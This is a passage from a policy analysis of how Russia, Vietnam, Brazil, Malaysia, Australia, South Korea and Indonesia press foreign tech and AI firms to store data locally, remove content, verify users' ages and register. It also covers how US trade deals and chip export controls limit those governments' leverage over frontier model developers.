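Russia has enforced its data storage law by blocking a website. The law, which took effect in September 2015, requires companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, took the professional network LinkedIn to court for keeping the data abroad, and also accused it of processing information about people who weren't members. LinkedIn lost its appeal on November 10, 2016, and Russia began blocking the site a week later. In January 2017, Apple and Google removed LinkedIn from their Russian app stores at the authorities' request.

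LinkedIn had about 6 million members in Russia out of some 467 million worldwide, or 1.3 percent, so it could do without them. Moving their records would probably have cost little, since the law allowed copies abroad, so the cost of storage alone is a weak explanation for the refusal. LinkedIn may have worried more that Russian security services would gain access to the data, or that other governments would make the same demand. In the decision model, the second concern is the cost of the precedent (E).

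Other companies refused and paid only small fines. In February 2020 a Moscow court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million rubles each, about $63,000, for not moving their data. Both stayed available until early 2022, when Russia restricted them after invading Ukraine. LinkedIn was smaller and less popular, so blocking it annoyed fewer people. A company deciding whether to obey a storage law therefore has to guess whether the government will single it out for blocking.

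Studies that compare many countries mostly measure the economic effects of these laws, not how many companies comply. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer et al., 2014) simulated packages of data rules that governments had passed or proposed, and estimated a loss of 1.7 percent of GDP for Vietnam and 0.5 percent for Indonesia. These estimates assume that the rules bind companies, but Vietnam's final rules exempt foreign companies until they defy the ministry, so the actual loss there is probably much lower.

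*How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (Cory and Dascoli, 2021) counted 62 countries with data localization measures, up from 35 in 2017. It estimated that a one-point rise on its index of data restrictions reduces a country's total trade output by 7 percent over five years. The study comes from a think tank that favors open trade, and it does not show whether any company moved its servers, made a local copy of its data or ignored the law.

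### Where AI developers offer local storage

AI developers now sell local storage as a feature, usually called data residency. By late November 2025, OpenAI offered eligible business customers storage in the United States, Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. The offer covered stored data, such as conversations and uploaded files. In most of these places, the computation that produces an answer could still happen elsewhere.

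Anthropic has relied more on its cloud partners. Since October 2025, Amazon has let customers in Japan and Australia use some Claude models with all processing done in their own country. For customers who buy directly, Anthropic introduced an option in February 2026 to keep processing in the United States for a 10 percent surcharge. The surcharge gives a rough idea of what the freedom to choose where to process data is worth to a developer, even in the country where it has the most computing capacity. The extra cost would probably be higher in a small market.

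Google offers local processing of some Gemini models in countries including India, Japan and Australia. It also sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on hardware in their own buildings, disconnected from the internet if they choose. Government agencies in Singapore were among the first users.

Customer demand explains these offers better than localization laws do. OpenAI's list included Singapore, Australia, Canada and Japan, though none of them has a general law requiring companies to keep all personal data in the country. It left out Vietnam and Indonesia, which both have rules that can require local storage or access to data. The offers also went to businesses, while a Vietnamese order would cover ordinary consumers as well.

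A country's law still affects developers indirectly, through customers that are willing to pay for local storage. A bank may ask for it because its regulator will hold the bank responsible for customers' records, and a hospital may find it easier to keep data in the country than to justify sending it abroad.

A developer can store conversations in Sydney while keeping the model's weights in the United States. Local processing puts a copy of the weights in the country, but it is normally the same model that the developer has already trained and tested for customers elsewhere. A disconnected copy might even weaken one safety practice, because the developer can't easily monitor it for misuse or switch it off.

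### What a ministry can check

Experience with storage and registration orders suggests that developers will eventually file the notices that Vietnam's AI law requires and name the representatives that South Korea requires, provided that regulators pursue them individually and can block those that don't comply. Filing the forms costs developers little and doesn't require them to change the model, while being blocked would cost them a lot.

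Registration is also unusually easy to enforce, because an Indonesian official can check the ministry's own database to see whether OpenAI has registered. Safety testing is much harder to check, and a threat to block the service is less useful when the ministry can't tell whether the company has complied.

Local storage wouldn't solve that problem, because most storage laws cover users' records and not a developer's internal experiments. Such laws could help investigators find out what a particular user did with a chatbot. In the Medicare breach, however, the evidence was in OpenAI's records of its own training and evaluation runs. An Australian law requiring OpenAI to keep Australian users' conversations in Sydney would not have covered those records.

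## Orders to remove content and keep out young users

Content orders are easier to enforce than most rules for foreign internet companies because an official can check whether a banned post is still online by opening it. Vietnam and Brazil have each made a large American platform hide posts or block accounts. Australia has told social networks to keep out children under 16, and chatbot providers to keep pornography and self-harm material from anyone under 18. Some of the companies involved, including Meta and Google, also train frontier models.

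### Vietnam slows Facebook down

Facebook keeps copies of some of its content on cache servers inside Vietnam so that pages load quickly. In February and March 2020 the government made internet providers take these servers offline, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp then had to send their data over international cables, which became so congested that other internet traffic slowed too.

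Reuters' *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources* (2020) reported that the servers stayed offline for about seven weeks. VNPT, a state-owned operator, said at the time that it was working to fix the problem. But a source at Facebook told Reuters that the operators turned the servers back on once Facebook committed to restricting more content. Facebook agreed to hide significantly more "anti-state" posts from users in Vietnam, though it didn't promise to grant every request. The posts stayed up for readers elsewhere, so this is step 2 on the scale from 0 to 4.

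Facebook's transparency reports show that it restricted 834 items in Vietnam under local law in the first half of 2020, up from 77 in the previous six months. Vietnamese officials have since put Facebook's compliance with removal requests at around 90 percent or more. The government calculates that rate itself, and the rate doesn't show how many of the posts were political.

Facebook had given way, but by November 2020 the government was threatening to shut it down in Vietnam unless it removed even more content, a company official told Reuters. Sources put Facebook's revenue in Vietnam at nearly $1 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of its worldwide total. That share was enough to make Facebook hide posts, and a smaller economy might supply about the same share of a frontier developer's revenue.

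### Brazil blocks X for 39 days

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X entirely. JURIST's *Brazil supreme court lifts ban on X* (2024) explains that the court had ordered X to block profiles that the court said were spreading anti-democratic views. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left nobody in the country to answer to the court for the company. Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the service on August 30, 2024, after Elon Musk refused to name a legal representative, according to CBS News' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts ban on social media site X*.

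To return, X had to obey the outstanding orders, pay the fines and appoint a representative, according to PPC Land. By the end of September it had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). It also paid 28.6 million reais, or about $5.1 million (Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024)), although it first sent the money to the wrong account. Service resumed on October 8.

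After X closed its office in Brazil, Moraes also froze the local accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. A frontier developer with a data center, a subsidiary or large customers in Brazil would be similarly exposed.

Unlike South Korea with OpenAI, Brazil got X to appoint a legal representative within weeks, but it had to cut off millions of Brazilians from the platform to do so.

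### Malaysia licenses the companies that didn't apply

From January 1, 2025, social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in Malaysia needed a license or risked being blocked (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia wants Big Tech to get licensed as Asia Pacific cracks down*).

On the day the rule took effect, the Chinese-owned services WeChat and TikTok already had licenses, Telegram was close to getting one, and Meta had started the process, according to The Star's *Four social media providers including Meta apply for licence* (2025). Google hadn't applied for YouTube. X hadn't applied either, and told the regulator it had fewer than eight million users in Malaysia (The Star's *Elon Musk’s X, Google yet to apply* (2025)).

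Almost a year later, TikTok, WeChat and Telegram were still the only licensed services. SoyaCincau (2025) found Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, X and YouTube operating without a license. Malaysia had not carried out its threat, probably because blocking WhatsApp or YouTube would have upset far more Malaysians than their lack of a license did.

The government instead began treating every service with eight million users as licensed on January 1, 2026, under a section of its 1998 communications act (Bernama's *Messaging, Social Media Platforms With 8 Million Users Deemed Licensed From 2026* (2025)). Malay Mail (2026) reported that the companies don't have to apply, pay a fee or renew, and that the license lasts until Malaysia revokes it. X wasn't on SoyaCincau's list of affected services, and when Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, it relied on its content law.

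The companies that ignored the licensing rule therefore faced no visible penalty, and the automatic license didn't require them to change anything at first (step 0). But Malaysia no longer needs their cooperation to bring them into the licensing system. South Korea could copy this by treating a developer's Korean subsidiary as its representative until the developer names someone else.

### Australia's minimum age

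Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X, to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million (about $35 million).

The platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, as Biometric Update pointed out, so many children must have had several accounts. The platforms had removed another 310,000 by March (Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*).

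Meta (2026) reported removing more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by June 30. It uses AI to search posts, comments and profiles for clues to a user's age, such as a birthday party or a school grade. It also raised its age rating to 16 in Apple's Australian app store, and in November it began using age ranges that parents can set on a teenager's phone. These are local changes (step 2), though Meta could use the same detection system if another country makes the same demand.

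The number of removed accounts makes the law look more effective than it has been. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families, and compared their answers from before the law with those from March 2026:

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Under-16s with a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

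About one in five of the children with accounts had therefore given them up or lost them, but few had stopped using social media. Most children who had accounts before the law either kept them or made new ones. Some platforms let a child repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026).

Later figures are no better. A study in the British Medical Journal found in June that 85 percent of the young people it surveyed still used restricted platforms. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives their ages as 12 to 15, but *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives them as 12 to 17. The wider range would include teenagers whom the law allows to have accounts.

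The government responded with a plan to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand documents (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October 20 the regulator was preparing a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but hadn't filed it (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

Denmark announced a minimum age of 15 and Malaysia one of 16 in November 2025, before the Australian law had taken effect. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, is also trying to build a coalition of countries on child safety. Australia may therefore have more influence through countries that copy its law than through its own market.

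### Age rules for chatbots

Australia's age rules for AI services come from nine industry codes, which the regulator, eSafety, can enforce. From March 9, 2026, services such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots (apps that play a friend or romantic partner) had to keep users under 18 from pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm and eating disorders. Some of the required age checks weren't due until June 27, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026).

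A week before the March deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products by trying prompts, reading their terms and asking the companies. Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) gives the results:

- Nine had age checks or had announced them.
- Eleven filtered the restricted content for everyone or planned to block all Australians.
- Thirty had taken no apparent steps.

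Most of the large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, were in the first two groups. Grok had neither an age check nor a filter on its text. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had done nothing, and one in six didn't publish an email address for complaints. The regulator would struggle to fine a company it can't find, so it said it might act against app stores and search engines instead. Apple and Google could remove an app from their Australian stores even if its developer never replied to the regulator.

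Several small services chose to leave Australia. HammerAI told Reuters that it would block Australians at first, and Chub AI withdrew after the regulator questioned it about child safety, according to eSafety. Three services that create fake nude images left in June after enforcement action (Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026)). The decision model predicts this, because an age check has a fixed cost that a small service may never earn back in Australia. The regulator called Chub AI's withdrawal a positive development, though it might not have welcomed the loss of a major service such as ChatGPT.

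Character.AI, a larger companion service, stayed in Australia and introduced age checks there in early 2026. It also removed its chat function for users under 18, but it had announced that change worldwide in October 2025, while it faced lawsuits in the United States over harm to teenagers. eSafety sent its questions that same month. The age checks are step 2 and easy to credit to Australia. The worldwide change is step 3, and the American lawsuits are the more likely cause.

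On January 20, 2026, seven weeks before the Australian deadline, OpenAI also began estimating which ChatGPT users worldwide are under 18 and limiting what those users see. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presented this as part of the company's own plans for teenage safety. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) connected it to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content, which gave the company a commercial reason to tell adults from children. The timing is also consistent with Australian influence, but OpenAI would probably have needed such a system anyway.

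On November 25, 2026, the Australian parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It requires online services, including chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm, and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue (McGuirk 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). An amendment made during its passage covers chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*).

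For Anthropic, 5 percent of 2025 revenue would have been about $229 million. Australia supplied about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue, by the rough estimate used earlier, so the maximum fine would equal about seven years of Australian sales. A fine that large is a strong reason to comply if compliance is cheap, or to leave the Australian market if it is expensive.

### What officials can see

The orders in this section differ in how easily a government can detect a violation and how much the company has to change.

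| Order | How an official can check | What the company must change |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a post | Open the link from inside the country | One item, for local users |
| Keep out children under 16 | Survey children, then examine the age checks | Accounts in that country |
| Stop a chatbot from giving certain answers | Ask it many times | Filters or instructions for local users |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Examine the developer's own experiments | Work done once for every country |

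Vietnam could tell the same day whether Facebook had hidden a post. Australia's regulator has a harder job. It must prove that a platform lacked appropriate systems, not just that some children still have accounts, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. To do that, it has to work out which steps each company could have taken, what they would have cost and how well they would have worked. This helps explain why nobody had filed a case ten months after the law took effect, even though parents could easily see the failures.

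Safety tests are even harder for outsiders to check. The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has argued that company policies and assurances can't show whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the skills and powers to examine AI systems themselves (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

Content orders also put at risk something the company has in the country. Facebook had servers in Vietnam, X had users and money in Brazil, and most large platforms sell local advertising. A chatbot provider has subscriptions and business customers, and an order about its chatbot's answers could put these at risk in the same way. But it is difficult to write an order that the provider can obey.

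### Can a government order a chatbot to stop saying something?

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a ministry can't send its provider a link to delete, as it could with an online post. The provider has to block a topic instead, either by instructing the model to avoid it or by filtering out forbidden answers. It can do either for one country alone, without retraining the model.

Filters make mistakes. Suppose users in a country ask 100,000 questions a day that would lead to forbidden answers on a banned subject, and the filter misses one in 1,000. The chatbot will still give 100 forbidden answers a day. A provider that faces a penalty for each one will probably block the whole subject, including harmless questions about it.

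Officials could check such a filter themselves. With 1,000 questions, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one failure at that error rate. If they asked 3,000 and found none, they could be about 95 percent confident that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 questions of the kind they tried. But users may phrase things differently, and their conversations are private, so a clean result wouldn't prove that the filter works in practice.

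The problem of missing links doesn't apply to Grok's public answers, because it posts them on X. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered about 50 of them blocked after Grok insulted President Erdoğan. The court could treat them like anyone else's posts, but blocking them didn't stop Grok from writing another insult.

Google has shown that a developer can restrict a chatbot's answers on a subject in selected countries. In early 2024, an Indian minister accused Gemini of breaking Indian law with its answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In March, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections, starting in countries with upcoming votes, such as India and the United States. India may have prompted the change, but Google was also worried about election misinformation in general.

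Some differences in a model's answers that seem to depend on the user's country come from the language of the question. South Korea's intelligence service reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean but said it originated in China when asked in Chinese. A model can learn such differences from its training data without the provider adding a setting for South Korea. To find out whether a provider varies answers by country, a tester would have to ask the same question in the same language from two countries, many times, because answers also vary by chance.

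### The same filter can hide a crime or a critic

Rights groups object that governments also use this kind of leverage to censor. Human Rights Watch criticized Facebook's concession in Vietnam as censoring dissent, and Vietnamese activists also condemned it (Radio Free Asia's *Facebook Under Fire For Helping Vietnam Censor Content*). Facebook said it acted to keep its services available to the millions of Vietnamese who rely on them every day (Reuters' *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic* (2020)).

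Vietnam's rules on AI are open to the same objection. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) explains that the country's cybersecurity law bans "toxic content", which ranges from scams to criticism of the state. In December 2025 a court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist living in Berlin, to 17 years in prison in his absence, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party leaders. In the same paper, a Vietnamese policy adviser says that the person who uses ChatGPT to make such content would be liable, not OpenAI, as long as the deepfake carried the label that the AI law requires. OpenAI would then have little legal reason to block political satire, though the people who make it could still be prosecuted.

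The Vietnamese government responds that AI has to develop within the law. This is true in any country, but it doesn't help critics if the law makes criticism a crime.

Critics have also accused Australia of censorship. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Digital Duty of Care Act a "blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador said that its vague definition of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech. In November the High Court heard challenges to the minimum age law from a rights group and from Reddit, both of which raised the issue of political expression. Wells replied that Australian children have a right to be free from harm.

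Australia and Brazil have safeguards that Vietnam lacks. Reddit could challenge the Australian law in an independent court, and the Brazilian court published its terms for X. In Vietnam, Facebook's servers went offline with no order that anyone could appeal. These are good reasons to treat the demands differently, but providers would use the same tools to comply with them. A provider that can hide self-harm material from Australian teenagers can also hide a corruption scandal from Vietnamese adults, so it can't credibly tell Vietnam's government that the request is technically impossible.

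Censorship is also harder to notice in a chatbot. The author of a post that Facebook hides can find out and complain, but a chatbot's user may never know that it left out a fact. OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users what kind of information it has omitted and why. That would help, but a government that wants to suppress a subject may also want to suppress the notice.

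## Trade pressure and control over access to models

A developer that objects to a foreign law can also ask the US government to get the law changed, preferably while it is still a draft. American business groups did something similar in Vietnam when they cited a trade framework while asking for a softer AI decree.

Tariffs make such requests hard to ignore because they hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The United States imported about $52 billion of goods from Malaysia in 2024. In November 2026 it was considering a tariff of 18 to 25 percent on Malaysian goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). On that volume of imports, the higher rate would add about $3.7 billion a year in duties compared with the lower one. Exemptions would reduce that sum and American buyers would pay part of it, but even a fraction of it would probably exceed what any frontier developer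 earns in Malaysia.

The decision model can also include lobbying. In the earlier example, ten countries adopted the same rule, and the developer did best by changing its model worldwide and earning 330. Without the rule it would earn 400. If lobbying costs 5 and has a 30 percent chance of getting the rule dropped, the developer's expected profit rises to 346. It should therefore lobby first, even if it is willing to comply.

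### What three governments promised

Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. The agreements offered the three countries lower tariffs than the United States had threatened. In return, the governments made promises about how they would treat American technology companies. The table draws on the agreements' texts and on *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison of ten such agreements by the industry association CCIA.

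| Promise | Malaysia | Cambodia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination against US digital services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No forced access to source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Yes, with the most exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Data can move abroad for business | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Indonesia will treat US privacy protection as adequate |
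| Promise specific to that country | Drop a 6 percent charge on revenue | No competition rules that unreasonably restrict US commerce | No compulsory support for news organizations |

American social media and cloud companies had to pay a 6 percent charge into a domestic fund to operate in Malaysia. The government had agreed to drop the charge before signing its trade deal with the US, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. Malaysia also promised to administer its laws on those companies in a "transparent, impartial, and non-discriminatory manner".

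Cambodia's promise covers future laws. The country "shall not introduce" a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce". CCIA found no similar clause in the other nine agreements.

Indonesia's promise on news would rule out a news bargaining law like Australia's or Canada's. The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026) reported that the promise also appears to conflict with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms' responsibility for journalism.

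In *Indonesia Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025), the technology industry association CCIA asked Indonesia to stop blocking American services under its registration rule. The digital provisions of the signed agreement do not include that commitment. Indonesia therefore kept the blocking power that got Steam to register. It had blocked Grok only weeks before it signed.

### Would a safety-testing rule break these promises?

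The main text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Neither do the digital provisions of the Indonesian agreement, and CCIA's comparison has no category for AI rules. A government that wants to regulate frontier models therefore has to work out how the agreements' general clauses would apply.

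Malaysia promised to avoid "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services". A testing rule for every model above a compute threshold would formally treat all developers alike, but most of those it covered would be American. The United States might call that discrimination. Malaysia could reasonably argue that a neutral rule is allowed, because the clause on digital taxes bans discrimination "in law or in fact" and the broader clause on digital services omits those words. A footnote also confirms that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest". The Indonesian clause has no such footnote.

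The clause on proprietary knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Malaysia can't make American companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A law that required developers to hand over a model's weights before launch would almost certainly break this promise. Requiring only the results of a developer's own tests might be allowed, although detailed results could also count as proprietary knowledge.

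Regulators may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". This exception would probably help them after an incident, but it is less suited to routine testing before every launch. It was also written for ordinary software and may not cover weights, since nobody wrote them as code, even though the ban is broad enough to include them.

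A government could reduce the risk of a dispute by testing models through the interface customers use. This would reveal many dangerous abilities without giving officials the weights. The government could also make testing a condition of its own purchases, since the Malaysian and Indonesian clauses on proprietary knowledge don't apply to government procurement.

Charging developers would be harder. The charge described earlier, which a government would waive for companies that let a public institute test their models, might look like a discriminatory digital tax because American firms would owe most of it. In Malaysia it would also resemble the 6 percent charge that the government agreed to drop.

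Other clauses affect how governments make rules. Indonesia promised to publish proposed regulations, consult "interested persons, domestic and foreign" and consider the effects of its proposals, according to the annex published by the World Trade Institute. These practices could improve a badly drafted AI law, and they also give foreign developers advance notice and a formal opportunity to object.

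Malaysia must consult the United States before it makes a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Indonesia must "communicate" with the United States before making such an agreement. If Southeast Asian governments tried to include a common rule on model testing in a digital trade agreement, the United States could argue that these requirements applied. A common rule is one of the few ways these countries could get a developer to change its model, so an early American objection could matter a great deal. The requirements wouldn't stop each government from passing an identical law on its own.

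### How binding are the agreements?

No neutral court decides what these clauses mean. A party that thinks the other has broken the agreement should ask for consultations when practicable, and may then act under its own law, which for the United States can mean imposing tariffs. Malaysia's promise is vague enough to allow many testing rules, but Malaysian officials have to consider how the United States would interpret it.

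It is unclear whether Malaysia's agreement still exists. Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to impose the tariffs that led to the agreement. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" the following month, according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). But neither government had sent the other a written notice ending it, according to RANE's *Malaysia, U.S. Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026).

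By November Johari, the minister who had called the agreement void, was citing it again and said Malaysia would keep negotiating until early 2027 to stop the total tariff from exceeding the agreed 19 percent. The United States could still use tariffs to put pressure on Malaysia, because it had found a different legal basis for them in an investigation into excess industrial capacity.

Labor rules show how an unratified promise can still have an effect. The agreement would have required Malaysia to ban imports made with forced labor. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that Malaysian goods faced a relatively low 10 percent tariff in July 2026, but that this rate depended on promised reforms on forced labor. The United States could also make tariff rates depend on the digital promises.

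Two days after the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, Indonesia said its trade agreement with the United States would go ahead (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Indonesia-United States Agreement Continues Despite U.S Supreme Court Ruling on Tariffs*, 2026). It then put off ratification when the United States opened new trade investigations (Juwita, *Indonesia puts off ratifying ART as US opens trade probes*, 2026). The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their procedures, and Indonesia has not done so, according to DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. Cambodia's agreement takes effect on the date of the last such notice, with no waiting period.

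Vietnam was still negotiating in late November. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reported hopes for a deal in December, when Vietnam's leader was due to attend a G20 summit in Florida. The October 2025 framework left the digital commitments for later talks. Because Vietnam's AI law leaves much to decrees, the government could soften the rules as part of a deal without having the National Assembly amend it.

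Thailand may be the next country to face trade pressure. It was still working on its AI law when it and the United States announced terms on November 17 in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026).

### South Korea's promise on platform rules

South Korean legislators have proposed laws to stop the largest online platforms from favoring their own services and to protect the businesses that sell through those platforms. In July 2025, 43 Republican members of the US House of Representatives asked the Trump administration to oppose the plans. They argued that the rules would burden American companies while sparing Chinese competitors.

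That November, the two governments published a trade and investment deal that addressed this complaint. They promised to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in digital policy, including online platform regulations. CCIA notes that this commitment is political and not legally enforceable. But South Korea has a strong reason to honor it, because a trade deal lowered the tariff on its exports from 25 to 15 percent in return for a $350 billion investment package.

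The promise covers laws on "digital services" in general, so it could also apply to the AI Basic Act. The act's compute threshold applies to Korean and foreign developers alike, but the duty to name a local representative applies only to foreign companies, so it is easier to challenge. South Korea can reply that its regulators already know where to find Korean companies. But the ministry, which has spent most of 2026 trying to get OpenAI to file a form, has to consider whether a $20,000 fine is worth a trade dispute.

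South Korea had its own reasons to give companies time, so its slow enforcement isn't evidence of American pressure. If it canceled an investigation or dropped a fine after the US government complained, that would be much better evidence.

### Does the pressure work?

The US administration openly opposed strict AI rules in autumn 2026, but it did not oppose every safeguard. In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 17, at a summit in Manila with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), he offered its members cooperation on superintelligence, according to a headline carried with Astro Awani's *Trump puji kerjasama Anwar, iktiraf perjanjian Malaysia-AS*. Two days later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's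 *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Canada provides the clearest case of a country dropping a digital law under trade pressure. It had passed a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, before any company had to pay, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

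Australia has resisted more successfully, passing both its news levy and its Digital Duty of Care Act despite American criticism. It sends only a small share of its exports to the United States and buys more American goods than it sells there, so tariffs threaten it less than they threaten Vietnam or Malaysia.

These disputes concerned taxes, news and online content. The United States has not similarly forced a smaller economy to drop a rule on testing frontier models, partly because so few have proposed one. Australia's planned law may be the first to test whether Washington would do so. If American officials object, they would most likely target compulsory independent evaluation.

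### Who controls the chips and the models

Besides trade agreements, the United States has influence because most smaller economies depend on it for AI models and the chips that run them. American export controls cover advanced AI chips, even those made in Taiwan.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of these chips to most countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, but not to South Korea or Australia. The rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold South Korea later adopted. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

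In June 2026 the US government placed a temporary export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic had already limited access to an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability, offering it to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

A country can lose access to a hosted model much faster than it loses computing power. If the United States stops chip exports to Malaysia, the chips already in Malaysian data centers keep working, but if it stops a developer from serving Malaysia, users there can lose the model the same day. Banks and government agencies that rely on the model to find flaws in their software would be at a disadvantage against attackers who still had access to a similar model.

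This dependence weakens a regulator in two ways. A government may avoid making demands if it fears being left out when access to the next powerful model is granted. And if Washington has already barred a developer from selling a model in the country, the local regulator can't secure a safety test by threatening to block the model or by offering access to the market.

The agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia strengthen American control. Malaysia promised to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies don't undermine them. Indonesia agreed to similar terms, including cooperation in checking who ends up using controlled goods. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it didn't promise either country any chips.

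Malaysia made a much more specific commitment: its multinational companies are to buy an estimated $150 billion of chips, aerospace components and data center equipment from American firms from 2025 to 2029, according to the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia* (2025). Malaysia offered these purchases in exchange for tariff relief, and the agreement doesn't connect them to model safety, although a customer that spends $30 billion a year would normally have some bargaining power.

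A new American chip rule further weakens Malaysia's position as a host of data centers. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had attracted both American and Chinese customers, so a landlord could look for a Chinese tenant if an American developer asked for better terms. The license requirement makes that alternative less reliable, and landlords will need new customers to replace any Chinese tenants that leave.

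The rule gives host governments one advantage. American officials can't easily see who is renting chips in Johor, so they need help from Malaysian inspectors. Malaysia could ask for safety tests in return, but it would probably ask for more chips or lower tariffs first.

### What smaller economies can bargain with

Several of these countries have assets that developers or their suppliers need.

| Asset | Main holders | What limits its use |
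|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Withholding it would hurt Korean companies |
| Chip packaging and testing | Malaysia, Vietnam | Manufacturers can shift work elsewhere over time |
| Land and power for data centers | Malaysia, Indonesia, Australia, Canada, Brazil | Countries compete for the same projects |
| Critical minerals | Indonesia, Malaysia, Australia | Trade agreements restrict some export limits |
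| Skilled workers | South Korea, Canada, Australia, Vietnam | People can move or work remotely |
| Many potential new users | Indonesia, Brazil, Vietnam | Most bring in little revenue today |

South Korea has the strongest asset because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it from idling. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with both companies to supply its planned data centers. OpenAI's agreement with South Korea's AI safety institute is separate and voluntary.

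South Korea's government can't easily use memory chips as leverage to demand a safety test. Samsung and SK Hynix own the factories and want to sell as much as they can. An export ban would cost them billions of dollars and could lead the United States to retaliate. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI processors, obtained special tariff treatment for its chips. That suggests governments use this kind of leverage, but mainly to protect their exports.

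Indonesia and Malaysia have partly given up another source of leverage. Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States. Malaysia agreed not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the US, according to the US trade office's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The status of both agreements is unclear, which may leave the two countries some room to change course.

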